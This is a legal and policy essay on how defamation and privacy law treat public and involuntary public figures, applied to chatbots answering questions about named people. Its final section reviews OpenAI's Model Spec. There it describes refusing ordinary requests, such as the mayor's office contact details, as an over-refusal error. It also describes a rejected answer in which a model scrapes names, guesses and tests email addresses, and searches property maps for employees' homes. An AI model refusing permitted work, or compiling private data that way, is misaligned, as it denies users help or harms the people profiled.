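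The magazine's researcher had read the official accident report and summarised it as listing "air control failures" among the causes or contributing factors. The writer turned this into partial blame, apparently thinking he was only improving the style. Dameron complained, and the magazine printed a correction. He then sued, saying that nobody had found him at fault and that a federal court had cleared him. He admitted he could not prove actual malice, so he could win only as a private figure.

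The trial judge considered Dameron a private figure but ruled for the magazine under a legal privilege for reports of government proceedings. In *Merle W. Dameron v. Washington Magazine, Inc* (1985), the D.C. Circuit rejected the privilege because readers could not tell from the sidebar that it drew on an official report. It still ruled for the magazine because Dameron had become an involuntary public figure, though only for discussion of that crash. Judge Abner Mikva wrote that Dameron had been on duty that day by "sheer bad luck".

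The second step of *Waldbaum* looks at what the plaintiff did to join the controversy. To reach this result, Mikva changed that step and asked only whether Dameron's role was central, even if passive. The other two steps were easily met. The cause of the crash was a public controversy because many people had died and the government ran the air-traffic system, and a sentence about blame was plainly germane to it. Mikva expected cases like this to be "few and far between".

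The sidebar did not give Dameron's name, which put him in an awkward position. To show that the sentence was about him, he argued that people still associated him with the crash. The court therefore saw no need to decide whether his public status had lapsed in the intervening eight years. (Someone who read the same sentence today could simply ask a chatbot who the controller was.)

Strasser has two main objections. The first is that Dameron only testified at an official inquiry, while Mary Alice Firestone had held press conferences and still counted as a private figure. Mikva could answer that press conferences help to show whether someone volunteered, and nobody thought Dameron had. The second objection is harder to answer. Mikva distinguished *Wolston* by suggesting that Wolston had a central role in one affair, his refusal to testify, and that the publisher had defamed him over another,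 Soviet espionage. But the Supreme Court had not treated Wolston as a public figure on either subject.

### The secretary at the Watergate

Ida Maxwell "Maxie" Wells was 23 when she became a secretary at the Democratic National Committee, in the Watergate complex in Washington, in February 1972. That June, police caught five burglars there, and the scandal that followed led President Richard Nixon to resign. Investigators learned that eavesdroppers had been listening to her boss's telephone, which she often used for personal calls, and that one burglar had a key to her desk. Wells left the job within six months. A grand jury subpoenaed her, and she later testified to a Senate committee, though not on television.

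G. Gordon Liddy helped organise the break-in and spent 52 months in prison for it. By 1991 he believed that the burglars were looking for photographs of prostitutes that visitors to the office could view at Wells's desk. He repeated this theory in speeches, and Wells sued him. Liddy's only source for the claim about the photographs was a disbarred lawyer with a long history of mental illness, and his own counsel had warned him not to rely on that man alone.

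Judge Frederick Motz of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland followed *Dameron* in *Wells v. Liddy* (1998). He rejected the argument that Wells had voluntarily become a public figure, but held that misfortune had made her an involuntary one. He acknowledged that there was little case law and that a higher court might disagree. The Fourth Circuit disagreed in *Ida Maxwell Wells v. G. Gordon Liddy* (1999).

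The appeals court first considered whether Wells was an ordinary limited-purpose public figure. She had written to the *New York Times* and spoken to the *Washington Post*, the BBC and a historian. Judge Karen Williams accepted that this proved she had access to the media, the first of the circuit's five factors, but did not accept that she had chosen a prominent role. Her letter responded to a review of a book that linked her to the prostitution story. In the interviews, she had answered reporters' questions about what she had witnessed. She had not tried to influence opinion on anything still in dispute, such as why the break-in happened.

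Williams then turned to *Dameron*. Bad luck, she observed, is "relatively common", so a class based on it could hardly be exceedingly rare. She thought the decision amounted to a return to *Rosenbloom*, because anyone defamed in a discussion of a public matter would have to prove actual malice. This overstates what Mikva had held. He required a central role in the controversy, which a mechanic who had once serviced the aircraft, for example, would not have had. But he did not explain how a judge should measure centrality, and Williams tried to supply a stricter test. The defendant must show that:

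1. the plaintiff has become a central figure in a significant public controversy, with regular media coverage of the plaintiff to prove it, and the statement arose in discussion of that controversy;
2. the plaintiff did something, or failed to do something required of them, in circumstances where a reasonable person would have expected publicity;
3. the controversy existed before the defendant made the statement; and
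4. the plaintiff was still a public figure at that time.

The second condition brings back a weaker form of Powell's fairness argument. The plaintiff need not have wanted attention or tried to influence anyone, but must have been able to foresee it.

Liddy could not satisfy the first condition. He found very few reports that mentioned Wells by name. Of the two main books advancing the prostitution theory, one named her on three pages out of several hundred and the other on six out of about five hundred. Williams concluded that she was "at most, a footnote" in the mass of writing about Watergate. He agreed that the key to the desk was an interesting mystery, but reasoned that calling someone a public figure "in a sense makes her name and her reputation public property", and that the public's possible interest in an unknown person was not enough to justify that. Wells could therefore pursue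 her claims over two of the speeches as a private figure.

Strasser argues that the condition about expecting publicity could eliminate the class or have no effect, depending on how strictly judges apply it. A controller like Dameron does not expect to end up in the newspapers when he starts an ordinary shift, but anyone who takes the job knows that a crash would attract attention. Dameron is therefore private if the judge asks what he expected from the shift, but public if the judge asks what he expected from the job. The second approach might also make any surgeon or bus driver public after a serious enough accident.

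### What the Georgia courts decided about Richard Jewell

Richard Jewell was a private security guard at Centennial Olympic Park in Atlanta during the 1996 Olympic Games. On 27 July he noticed an unattended knapsack under a bench, alerted a state officer and helped move people away before the bomb inside it exploded. The attack left two people dead and more than 100 wounded. News organisations called Jewell a hero, and he reluctantly gave television interviews that his employer had scheduled. Three days after the bombing, the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* reported that the FBI suspected him of planting the bomb. For the next 88 days reporters camped outside the apartment where he was living with his mother. The Justice Department cleared him in October, and Eric Rudolph later admitted to the attack.

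The Georgia courts relied mainly on a finding that Jewell had become a public figure voluntarily, although people often cite him as the standard example of an involuntary one. The trial judge decided that he had done so by using "his credibility and newfound publicity to relieve the anxiety of the public", according to *Jewell deemed voluntary 'limited purpose public figure'* (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, 1999). Jewell had given ten interviews and taken part in a photo shoot. Feldman's case summary, *Atlanta Journal-Constitution v. Jewell*, adds that he had encouraged the public to keep coming to the park and said its security staff were sufficiently trained.

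Jewell replied that he had spoken only as an eyewitness. The Georgia Court of Appeals disagreed in *Atlanta Journal-Constitution v. Jewell* (2001) and upheld the finding that he was a voluntary limited-purpose public figure in the controversy over the park's safety. It added that he would have been an involuntary public figure in any case because, like Dameron, he "had the misfortune to have a tragedy occur on his watch". The state's supreme court refused to review the decision (RCFP, *High court refuses to hear Jewell appeal*, 2002).

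Calling Jewell's interviews voluntary is a stretch, because he was reluctant and his employer arranged them. He also gave them while he was regarded as a hero, before the newspaper had named him as a suspect. Still, telling people that the park was safe was an attempt to influence them, and merely describing the knapsack would not have been. The Fourth Circuit drew a similar distinction when it classed Wells as a witness.

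Whether Jewell was a public figure mattered less than the years of argument about it would suggest. After his death, the case returned to the Georgia Court of Appeals, which in *Bryant v. Cox Enterprises, Inc.* (2011) rejected his estate's claims over articles reporting that investigators thought he had planted the bomb. The judges considered the articles substantially true when published, because investigators had suspected him and the articles included evidence in his favour. A private figure would have lost on that point too. A chatbot that repeated the suspicion today without mentioning that he was innocent could not so easily rely on the same reasoning.

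### Relatives

Dameron, Wells and Jewell each came to public attention through a job. Strasser thinks all three could arguably count as involuntary public figures, given how much coverage the events attracted. He is more critical of courts that have classified people this way because of who their relatives were.

In 1976 a federal appeals court considered a suit by the television host Johnny Carson and his wife, Joanna Holland, over an article that portrayed her as having broken up his previous marriage. The judges wrote that the wife of someone so famous "more or less automatically" becomes at least a part-time public figure. In 1980 another appeals court applied similar reasoning to John Brewer, whose wife, Anita, had dated Elvis Presley about two decades earlier. A newspaper had falsely suggested that the Brewers were no longer married and that Anita was seeing Presley again. John Brewer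 had played professional football, but the court considered him a public figure because of his marriage.

Karen Zupnik had even less to do with her own publicity. Connecticut's health authorities had accused her husband, a doctor, of negligence, and the case attracted intense coverage. A newspaper wrongly reported that a woman blamed both Zupniks for her drug addiction. The woman had actually accused Karen Zupnik of helping her husband hide property from people who might win money from him in court. In 1998 a federal judge agreed that Karen Zupnik had not sought a public role, but held that she had one because of her marriage.

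Children can also become public figures without choosing to. In 1977 a federal appeals court in New York held that the sons of Julius and Ethel Rosenberg were public figures because of the long debate over their parents' trial. The boys were ten and six when the United States executed their parents for conspiring to spy for the Soviet Union.

The best argument for including relatives comes from a 2007 Tennessee case. A television station reported that a senior police officer had stopped colleagues from arresting his brother-in-law, Brad Lewis. The colleagues had allegedly found Lewis with a sawn-off shotgun, cash and gambling equipment. The state appeals court held that Lewis was an involuntary public figure because his part in the story was essential to explaining what the officer had done. The judges feared that reporters might otherwise hesitate to expose official misconduct whenever it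 involved a private person.

Strasser accepts that the public needed to hear about the officer, but points out that the same reasoning would apply if Lewis had been a college roommate. The station did not need the extra protection either. It would have won even if Lewis had been a private figure, because the trial judge had already found that no reasonable juror could call it negligent.

The Fourth Circuit was much more protective in *Foretich*, a 1994 decision about a custody dispute. Elizabeth Morgan had hidden her daughter because she believed the girl's father, Eric Foretich, and his parents were sexually abusing her. Morgan spent 25 months in jail for refusing to say where the girl was. Prosecutors never charged the Foretiches. The grandparents gave interviews, attended press conferences and appeared on national television, then sued over a television film in which the character based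 on Morgan referred to the girl's "abusers".

The court agreed that the custody battle had become a public controversy, but still classed the grandparents as private because they had mainly been defending themselves. Strasser finds this surprising, since the grandparents could reach a national audience whenever they needed to. But if replying to a terrible accusation made people public figures, they would have to choose between defending themselves and keeping their legal protection. The ruling is still hard to reconcile with the treatment of Karen Zupnik, who became public without trying to influence anyone.

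### Whether to keep the class

The Fourth Circuit noted that courts had found so few involuntary public figures by 1999 that Rodney Smolla, who wrote a treatise on defamation, questioned whether the class still existed. The case for abolishing it starts from Powell's reasoning. If public figures have a heavier burden because they accepted scrutiny, people who never accepted it should not have the same burden. Even without the class, the press would keep the protection that *Gertz* gives it against private plaintiffs, including the limits on punitive damages.

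However, a trial over negligence can be expensive even for a careful publisher. A historian writing about a plane crash cannot leave out the air traffic controller, but may play down his role if an honest mistake could lead to a lawsuit. Brennan made essentially this argument, and it is most persuasive for people like Dameron, whose conduct was the subject of the debate.

*Finding the Lost Involuntary Public Figure* (Usman, 2014) argues that courts should define the class of involuntary public figures properly and use it. It argues that courts that neglect the class distort the meaning of "voluntary", which they need to classify everyone else. The finding that Jewell volunteered looks like an example. Judges who believe the press needs protection will probably find a way to provide it, and without an involuntary class the easiest way is to treat reluctant interviews as a bid for influence.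 Other people who give reluctant interviews may then lose their private status too.

Usman's approach would not have helped Jewell, who would have had to prove actual malice under either label. But it would make the reason for that burden clearer and easier to challenge. Strasser wants the Supreme Court to set out when the status applies, because at present the same person could be public in one court and private in another. If the status survives, the safest version would cover people whose own actions are the subject of a public dispute. Spouses and children would remain private unless they had taken part.

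### The person in a viral video

None of these cases involved a viral video, but under their tests the man standing at the back of the supermarket is fairly clearly a private figure. Millions of views do not turn a fight into a public controversy, because *Firestone* requires public debate, not just public interest. Even if the video started a serious debate, perhaps about how the shop's guards treat customers, he had no central role in it. Under the Fourth Circuit's test, he also did nothing that a reasonable person would expect to attract publicity.

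The answer is less certain for the man who threw the first punch. If the fight was over a parking space, there is still no public controversy, and the U.S. Supreme Court held in *Wolston* that committing a crime does not automatically make someone a public figure. But suppose a customer died, the state legislature held hearings on shop security, and news organisations reported on the man by name for weeks. He would be at least as central as Dameron was, and under the D.C. Circuit's approach he would probably be a public figure on the subject of the fight.

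In the Fourth Circuit, the judge would also have to decide whether a man who started a fight in a shop should have expected publicity. Few people doing so in 1999 would have expected a national audience. Now most bystanders carry a camera, and a judge could decide that anyone who behaves badly in public should expect to appear online. That reading would make the class of involuntary public figures very large, which Williams was trying to prevent. Under her test, though, publicity must have been likely, and most videos of fights never reach many people.

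What these men do afterwards also affects whether they become public figures. Under *Foretich* and *Wells*, either of them could deny an accusation or describe what he saw without becoming one. If the man at the back began campaigning for tighter rules on security guards, he would become a limited-purpose public figure on that subject. Georgia's courts might go further. The Jewell decision suggests that he could become a public figure on the question of the shop's safety if he told several television reporters that it was safe and that people should keep going there.

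Suppose that people online identify the wrong man as the attacker, when he was at home at the time. *Hutchinson* would stop whoever started the rumour from using the resulting attention as a defence, but perhaps not someone who repeated it later. The Fourth Circuit's test would protect the man because he did nothing. The D.C. Circuit's test protects him less clearly because it does not require a deliberate act. But Dameron was on duty when the plane crashed, and a court would have to extend that decision considerably to cover someone whose only connection to an event is a false rumour.

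All of these tests concern false statements. The chatbot user in the original example asked who the man at the back was and where he worked, and a correct answer would not be defamation.

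## True but private facts, and other ways of grading publicness

Most privacy questions users ask a chatbot concern true facts, such as where someone works or why a marriage ended. The defamation classes do not determine which of those facts people may repeat. If a model accurately reported that the pipeline organiser's husband had left her, she would have no defamation claim, whichever class she belonged to.

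### The private-facts claim

American law handles true statements through a separate lawsuit, the private-facts claim. Its standard wording comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 652D* (1977). The Institute is a group of judges, professors and practising lawyers who summarise judge-made law, and courts often adopt their summaries. Under § 652D, someone who publicises another person's private life is liable if the publicity would be highly offensive to a reasonable person and the matter is "not of legitimate concern to the public".

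Publicity means telling the public at large, or so many people that the fact is almost certain to become generally known. In one of the Institute's examples, a creditor invades a debtor's privacy by posting the unpaid debt in his shop window, but not by writing to the debtor's employer about it. A chatbot that tells one user about the organiser's marriage is more like the creditor who writes to the employer, even if thousands of other users could get the same answer by asking.

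Some courts have relaxed this requirement. Joy Miller told the nurse at Motorola, where she worked, about her mastectomy after the nurse promised confidentiality. A colleague later revealed that she had heard about it, and Miller took early retirement. In a 1990 decision excerpted in SeltzerWiki's online collection *Privacy Torts*, the Illinois appeals court let her private-facts claim go ahead, reasoning that disclosure to a small group can be just as devastating as wider disclosure when the plaintiff has a special relationship with the group's members. That reasoning suits chatbots better than the shop window example does, because the one user who asks about a woman's marriage may be her employer or her former husband.

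The fact must also be private. Nobody is liable for repeating what is in an open public record, such as a marriage record or a court filing. In *Cox Broadcasting Corp. v. Cohn* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court made part of this rule constitutional law when it protected a broadcaster that had named a rape victim after a reporter found her name in the indictments. If the organiser's husband described her supposed affair in an open divorce file, she would probably have no private-facts claim against anyone who accurately reported the filing.

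What people do in view of others usually counts as public too. In 1947 *Harper's Bazaar* illustrated an article about love with a photograph of a couple named Gill, taken at their ice-cream stand in a Los Angeles market. The man had his arm around the woman, and the magazine had not asked their permission. California's highest court decided in 1953 that the photograph alone did not invade their privacy, because it only showed their pose to "a somewhat larger public" than the people in the market. Justice Carter dissented, arguing that being seen by a "tiny fraction of the public" is not consent to being seen by millions of readers. He wrote that the majority's view would let a magazine freely print a picture of someone whose buttons had accidentally come undone in the street.

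The dissent describes the problem with viral videos well, but the majority's view is closer to the general rule. The Institute gives the example of a newsreel that shows a man walking past with a rip in the seat of his trousers, and says this does not invade his privacy.

The man at the back of the supermarket would also have trouble showing that the disclosure was offensive. The Institute would give no remedy for a report that someone fell downstairs and broke an ankle, because a reasonable person would not feel seriously aggrieved by it. An employer's name is usually even less embarrassing, but it may allow an angry stranger to find him. Because the claim was designed for humiliating facts, it does little to protect people when a fact is dangerous but not embarrassing.

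### What the public may legitimately want to know

A person's publicness matters to the claim because the disclosed matter must be of no legitimate public concern. The Institute distinguishes voluntary from involuntary public figures, but it uses the second term far more broadly than Justice Powell did in *Gertz*, to include people accused of crimes, victims of crimes and accidents, and people who happen to be present. In one example, a customer who goes into a shop for a cigar during a police raid on suspected gamblers has no claim when television shows officers questioning him.

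The man in the supermarket is in much the same position. He is a private figure if someone lies about his part in the fight, but under the Institute's definition he may be an involuntary public figure if someone tells the truth about it.

Legitimate concern covers whatever people customarily regard as news, and the Institute concedes that publishers and broadcasters have largely defined that themselves. The public's interest can also extend "to some reasonable degree" beyond the news event, for example to the life history of a murder defendant or the home life of a film actress. It stops at "morbid and sensational prying into private lives for its own sake", and even the actress may be entitled to keep her sexual relations private.

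The Institute also says that the facts revealed should be in some proportion to the reason the person is public. A newspaper may print facts about a murderer or the president that it might not be allowed to print about someone hurt in a car accident. If a reporter covering the accident discovers that an injured woman lives with a man who is not her husband, publishing that "may be but is not definitely" an invasion of her privacy.

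A model could use the idea of proportion, which ties how much to say about a person to the reason for asking. The rest of the test in Section 652D is a poor guide because it sets out when a court will award damages, and much lawful disclosure is still cruel. According to the Institute, for example, a newspaper may report that a twelve-year-old girl has given birth and print her picture with the baby. An AI company would presumably want its model to show more restraint.

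Even this limited claim may conflict with the First Amendment. The Institute noted in 1977 that the Supreme Court had left open whether states could ever impose liability for publishing true private facts.

### The child prodigy

The best-known American case about true facts and people who are no longer famous is *Sidis v. F-R Pub. Corporation*, decided by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit in 1940. William James Sidis lectured to mathematicians on four-dimensional bodies at eleven and graduated from Harvard at sixteen. He later had a breakdown, came to hate his former life and took clerical work that required no unusual mathematical talent. He also tried to conceal who he was.

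In August 1937 the *New Yorker* tracked down Sidis for a feature called "Where Are They Now?" The article described his untidy room in a "shabby" part of Boston, his odd laugh and his collection of streetcar transfers. Sidis sued for invasion of privacy but did not dispute the facts in the article. His privacy claims relied on the laws of five states and a New York statute against using people's names for advertising or trade.

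Judge Clark called the article "a ruthless exposure of a once public character". He conceded that it would have invaded privacy by the standards of Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, whose 1890 article on the right to privacy is the starting point for this area of law. Warren and Brandeis would have allowed scrutiny of an official's life where it bore on fitness for office, but they thought that some things "all men alike are entitled to keep from popular curiosity".

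Sidis lost anyway. Clark held that his later life was of public concern because it showed whether he had fulfilled the promise that the public had wondered about in 1910. Clark accepted that some revelations might be intimate and unwarranted enough to "outrage the community's notions of decency", but said that truthful remarks about a public character's dress, speech and habits usually would not do so. Sidis had also alleged malice, which in 1940 still meant something like ill will. Clark replied that malice cannot make it unlawful to publish a truth that does not otherwise invade anyone's privacy.

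This reasoning is a problem because it never stops applying. Any former celebrity's obscurity answers the question of what became of them, and the story gets better the harder they have tried to be forgotten. A user who names a forgotten child star and asks a chatbot where he is now wants much the same article.

The American Law Institute accepted the result and used a thinly disguised Sidis as an example of lawful publicity. But it also advised courts to consider how much time has passed, especially when publicity would ruin a reformed criminal's new life. In its example, a newspaper exposes Jean Valjean, the former convict in *Les Misérables*, with the help of Inspector Javert. Even if an old public record remains open, it added, pointing out where the person is now "raises a quite different problem". This distinction is hard to reconcile with *Sidis*, since the magazine had told readers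 where he was living, but it is a sensible one for a model to make.

### Moving the public-figure classes into privacy law

If the news test protects so few people, courts could replace it with defamation law's more carefully defined classes of plaintiff. Gilles (2005) examines that proposal in *Public Plaintiffs and Private Facts*. She notes that state courts have always considered whether the plaintiff is public when deciding privacy cases. The U.S. Supreme Court, however, had repeatedly seemed to reject making that status part of the constitutional test for privacy suits.

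That began to change with the Supreme Court's *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001). Someone had illegally recorded a telephone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union during a pay dispute. One of them talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members, and a radio host who had played no part in the interception broadcast the tape. The Court protected the broadcast, mainly because of its subject. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that taking part in public affairs brings "an attendant loss of privacy". Justice Breyer, joined by Justice O'Connor, agreed with the result but gave weight to the speakers' status as limited public figures who had entered a public controversy. He also considered the apparent threat of violence.

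Gilles predicted that a plaintiff's status would become part of constitutional privacy law. She objected to Breyer's method, which she called "multifactored" and "ad hoc". She argued that if the Court adopted a public-figure rule for privacy, it should use fixed definitions like those in libel law. Powell had preferred broad rules in *Gertz* for similar reasons. Fixed classes might also protect bystanders better than the news test does. The cigar customer would be a private figure, and a publisher would need a better reason to show his face than that he happened to be there.

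But the usual justifications for the classes do not transfer easily to true but private facts. One is that public figures can use their access to the press to correct a lie, but a senator cannot correct an accurate report of a child's illness, and responding to it would spread the news further. The argument that public figures accepted scrutiny works better, though it covers only the scrutiny they accepted, which for the organiser meant scrutiny of her campaign and not of her marriage.

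Another problem is that a true statement contains no falsehood for the publisher to have been careless about, so the class would instead have to determine whether the public is entitled to the fact.

Germaneness, unlike the all-purpose class, is worth taking from defamation law. For a limited-purpose public figure, it could limit which true facts are open to discussion. The organiser's arrests at protests are germane to the pipeline dispute, but her divorce is not. The all-purpose class has no comparable limit, so applying it to true facts would expose the sexual relations that even the Institute would let a film actress keep to herself.

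### European balancing

European courts have mostly avoided sorting people into fixed classes and treat a person's public role as one consideration among several. We can compare their approach with Wikipedia's rules and with contextual integrity, a theory of privacy, by applying each to the same question about the organiser. Twelve years have passed since the company abandoned the pipeline. Police arrested her twice at protests, but prosecutors dropped both cases. She is divorced and works as a receptionist for a dentist, whose website lists the staff. A user types in her name and asks for everything the model can find.

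The European Court of Human Rights has to reconcile the right to respect for private life (Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights) with freedom of expression (Article 10). Its leading case on the press, *Axel Springer AG v. Germany* (2012), began when police arrested a television actor for possessing cocaine. The newspaper *Bild* reported the arrest and later his conviction, and German courts banned it from repeating most of what it had printed. The German government argued that the public knew the police superintendent he played far better than it knew the actor.

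The European judges found that the bans violated *Bild*'s freedom of expression and could discourage other reporting, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory. They set out six criteria:

- whether the report contributes to a debate of general interest;
- how well known the person is, and what the report is about;
- how the person has behaved towards the media in the past;
- how the journalist got the information, and whether it is true;
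- the content, form and consequences of the publication; and
- how severe the penalty was.

The judges thought that an arrest and conviction were of some general interest, but that the degree could vary with the person's fame (O Fathaigh, 2012, *Grand Chamber seeks to clarify balancing of Article 10 and Article 8*). The actor had also given interviews about his private life, including his drug use. If a national court has weighed the criteria properly, the European judges need "strong reasons" to overrule it, so courts in different countries can reach different results on similar facts.

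If the organiser lived in Europe, a newspaper reporting on the protests at the time could very probably have named her and mentioned her arrests. The arrests were part of a public debate in which she had sought publicity for her side, but her divorce added nothing to that debate.

Twelve years later, the more relevant law concerns search engines. Mario Costeja González, a Spaniard, found that a Google search for his name led to an old newspaper notice about the auction of his property to pay social security debts. EU Law Radar's *Case C-131/12, Google Spain* reports that the newspaper refused to take the notice down. The European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), then had to decide whether Google must remove the link from searches for his name, even though the notice was true and lawful.

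In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the CJEU held that a search engine can be required to remove links from the results for a person's name. It reasoned that such a search gives a "structured overview" of the person from scattered facts that would otherwise be very hard to connect. The list of results can therefore intrude on someone's privacy more than the original page. Even accurate information can become irrelevant or excessive over time. The person's rights generally outweigh other users' interest in finding the page, but the balance depends on how sensitive the information is and on "the role played by the data subject in public life".

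The EU replaced the directive behind that ruling with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2018, but the basic procedure is the same. The person asks the search company to remove a link, and the company makes the first decision. Anyone it turns down can go to a national data-protection authority or to court. In 2019 the CJEU held that search companies do not have to remove links worldwide. Another ruling that year listed what they should consider when a link concerns criminal proceedings, including how serious the offence was, how the case ended, how long ago it was and the person's role in public life. If the link stays, the company must still arrange the results so that they reflect the current legal position. Since 2022, people who say a page is false have had to supply reasonable evidence, but they do not need to win a lawsuit against the publisher first.

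The organiser would have a good case for removing the stories about her arrests from searches for her name, because the prosecutors dropped the charges and she left public life long ago. Someone who searched for the pipeline could still find the same stories. A model could make the same distinction by mentioning her arrests in a history of the protests and leaving them out when a user gives only her name. The CJEU's concern about profiles applies more strongly to a chatbot than to a search engine, because the model writes the profile itself.

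European balancing therefore grades each disclosure, with the person's public role as one factor. This takes a lot of information, including how the criminal case ended and what the person does now. It also depends on having something to remove, such as a link in search results, and a trained model has no separate entry for the organiser's arrests. In *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, King and Saade (2026) call the GDPR "fundamentally incompatible" with how companies build these models. People have already filed data-protection complaints about what chatbots produced.

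### Wikipedia's rules on living people

Wikipedia's volunteer editors, much like language models, write summaries about named people from published sources. Under the English-language site's policy on biographies of living persons, they must write conservatively and with regard for the subject's privacy. The policy sets different rules for different kinds of people.

For well-known public figures, editors should include a relevant incident if several reliable, independent sources have documented it, even if the subject wants it left out. The policy's example is a messy divorce, which editors should omit unless it matters to the article and reliable sources have reported it. For relatively unknown people, editors should include only material relevant to the reason the person has an article. They must also seriously consider leaving out an accusation that someone who is not a public figure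 committed a crime, unless a court has convicted that person.

Someone known for one event should generally not have an article if they otherwise keep a low profile and either the event was insignificant or their part in it was minor or poorly documented. Editors often omit a private person's name even from the article about the event if the name has not spread widely. The man at the back of the supermarket would get no biography, and an article about the fight would have little reason to name him.

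The organiser led a campaign for years, so she is more than a participant in one event. If only the regional press covered her, editors would probably treat her as relatively unknown. They would describe the campaign and might well leave out the arrests, because neither led to a conviction. They would also leave out the divorce and the job at the dentist's, which have nothing to do with why people wrote about her. If national newspapers had followed her for a decade and covered the arrests in detail, editors would probably include them.

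The policy grades the person, mostly by the amount and quality of published coverage, and then grades each fact by its relevance and sources. A model that can search the web could apply much of the policy, because doing so doesn't require working out whether someone chose to become public or why the user is asking. However, a lot of hostile coverage can make someone look well known, the problem the Supreme Court confronted in *Hutchinson*. The rule about single events helps with that unless the accusations continue.

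Editors can also withhold a fact more easily than a model can, because readers may never notice that an article omits it. But a user who asks whether the organiser was ever arrested will notice if the model declines to answer, and may take the refusal as a yes.

### Contextual integrity

Wikipedia's editors rely on published sources, but a fact published in one setting is not always suitable for another. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum built on that point a theory of privacy she calls contextual integrity. In her view, people share information under the norms of a particular setting, and a disclosure invades privacy when it breaks those norms. Patients expect their doctors to pass symptoms to a specialist but not to an employer. To judge a disclosure, one has to know who sends the information, who receives it, whom it concerns, what kind it is, and on what terms the sender got it.

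In *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022) applied the theory to language models and warned against assuming that text is meant for everyone just because anyone can read it. A programmer may post a home address on the code-sharing site GitHub so that collaborators can get in touch, and some people post others' private information to expose them.

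They also explained why secrets are so hard to remove from the training text. In one of their examples, Alice texts her friend Bob about her divorce. Deleting everything Alice wrote is not enough, because Bob's reply repeats the news. Deleting the whole conversation is not enough either, because Bob has also told Charlie. A filter that looks for telephone numbers and passwords will miss all of this. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any one record can affect the model, does not fully solve the problem, because the same secret can appear in many people's records.

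Brown and colleagues concluded that developers should train models only on text that people intended for fully public use. That would protect Alice, but it would not help the organiser much, since reporters wrote about her arrests for anyone to read. It would not have helped Sidis either. So someone has to consider the setting both when the developer chooses the training text and when the model answers.

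The theory gives different results for different users who ask about the organiser. The arrests were news about a public dispute, so telling a historian of the protests about them fits the way the information first circulated. If the model learned of the divorce from a friend's post in a support group, repeating it to a stranger would break the group's norms. The dentist's website names her as the receptionist for patients, so a patient who wants to know whom to ask for at the front desk should get an answer. But if a user asks about the woman who stopped the pipeline and then asks where to find her, answering would require the model to connect two pages that nobody had connected. Neither page intrudes on her much by itself, but a man who lost his job on the pipeline could use them together to find her at work.

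Contextual integrity grades the flow of information from one setting to another, so it can distinguish cases that the other approaches treat alike. But it also needs the most information. A model often cannot determine how a fact entered its training text, and users can lie about who they are. Brown and colleagues argued in 2022 that models could not understand context. Models have improved a great deal since then, but Brown and colleagues also pointed out that the necessary information is often missing from the text, a problem that better reasoning does not solve.

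The norms of a setting can also protect people who do not deserve it. Suppose the senator in the original example privately emailed the company that would gain from the bill, promising to vote for it. Both sides expected the emails to stay confidential, so a journalist who published them would break a norm. Nissenbaum's theory lets people challenge a norm when a new flow of information would better serve important moral and political values. But anyone who uses that exception for the senator's emails has to explain why the public is entitled to read them, and much of the explanation will be that a senator wrote them.

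## What AI companies' written rules say about named people

Some companies that build chatbots have already written rules on named people, although judges and philosophers have yet to agree on the subject. OpenAI's rule is about a hundred words long and appears in the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave in ChatGPT and in products that other businesses build on them.

In the version dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) tells its models not to answer requests for "private or sensitive information about people", even if the information is online. Whether a fact is private or sensitive depends partly on context. For public figures, a model should be able to give information that is "generally public and unlikely to cause harm through disclosure". The model should cite a source for any personal data where possible.

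### A rule that nobody can switch off

OpenAI gives each instruction in the Model Spec a level of authority. Root rules have the highest, and neither users nor developers (the businesses that build products on the models) can override them. The privacy rule is a root rule, so a people-search company that builds a product on an OpenAI model cannot turn it off for its customers.

OpenAI also treats private data as restricted content, the same category as instructions for making weapons, and allows no exception for informational or historical purposes. This is stricter than the law, under which a private-facts claim fails if the public has a legitimate interest in the fact. Under the Model Spec, that interest can matter only when the model decides whether the fact is private. If the model decides that it is, even an excellent reason for asking, such as historical research, doesn't change the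 answer.

This strictness can limit how much a model helps in an emergency. Another root rule requires models to try to prevent imminent harm, but when two root rules conflict, the model should default to inaction. Suppose a user says that a friend has posted a suicide note and asks for the friend's home address. The model can still urge the user to call emergency services, but it probably cannot look up the address.

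The privacy rule mentions public figures but does not define the term. It does not mention people who are public on only one subject or people who became public unwillingly. The sentence about public figures can also be read in two ways. It may be an exception that lets the model share some facts about famous people that it must withhold about everyone else, or a reminder not to refuse an ordinary question merely because it concerns someone famous. OpenAI's examples mostly support the second reading.

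### The mayor, the estate agents and the employees

In the first example, a user in Toronto asks for the mayor's phone number and email address. The model should give the contact details of the mayor's office, and OpenAI marks it as an error to refuse on privacy grounds. When the user then asks for her personal mobile number, the model should decline and offer to help the user reach her through official channels.

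Another user wants a list of estate agents who sell homes in Plano, Texas. The model should supply names and contact details, and refusing in order to protect the privacy of private individuals is again a mistake.

In the last example, a user who hopes to propose a partnership to a company called Acme asks for a list of everyone who works there, with their emails, home addresses, phone numbers, Social Security numbers and credit card details. The model should withhold the sensitive items and suggest another way to start the conversation. OpenAI rejects a bare refusal here too. It also rejects an answer in which the model collects employees' names from LinkedIn, guesses their email addresses and sends test messages to see which ones bounce, then searches a city property map for their homes.

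Whether someone is a public or private figure explains very little about when OpenAI lets the model share a phone number. The model must not share the mayor's mobile number, although she is a public official. It may share an ordinary estate agent's number but not an Acme employee's, although both are private figures under *Gertz*. The difference is that estate agents advertise their numbers because they want strangers to call. OpenAI is relying on the kind of fact and the setting in which someone made it available, which is close to contextual integrity.

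The Acme example leaves open whether a model may share names and email addresses, since the approved answer does not include them in its list of what the model cannot share. A model could reasonably infer that it may pass on an email address from the company's contact page but may not work out an unpublished one. The same distinction would help the man at the back of the supermarket, whose name and workplace a model might otherwise piece together from a comment thread and a staff directory.

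### What the examples leave out

All three examples concern contact details and identity or card numbers. None is about an arrest, an illness or a divorce, the facts that most often divide judges. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, a commentary on a later version, that many newly added examples have "overdetermined answers" and teach little about difficult cases. A request for the credit card details of a company's entire staff has the same weakness.

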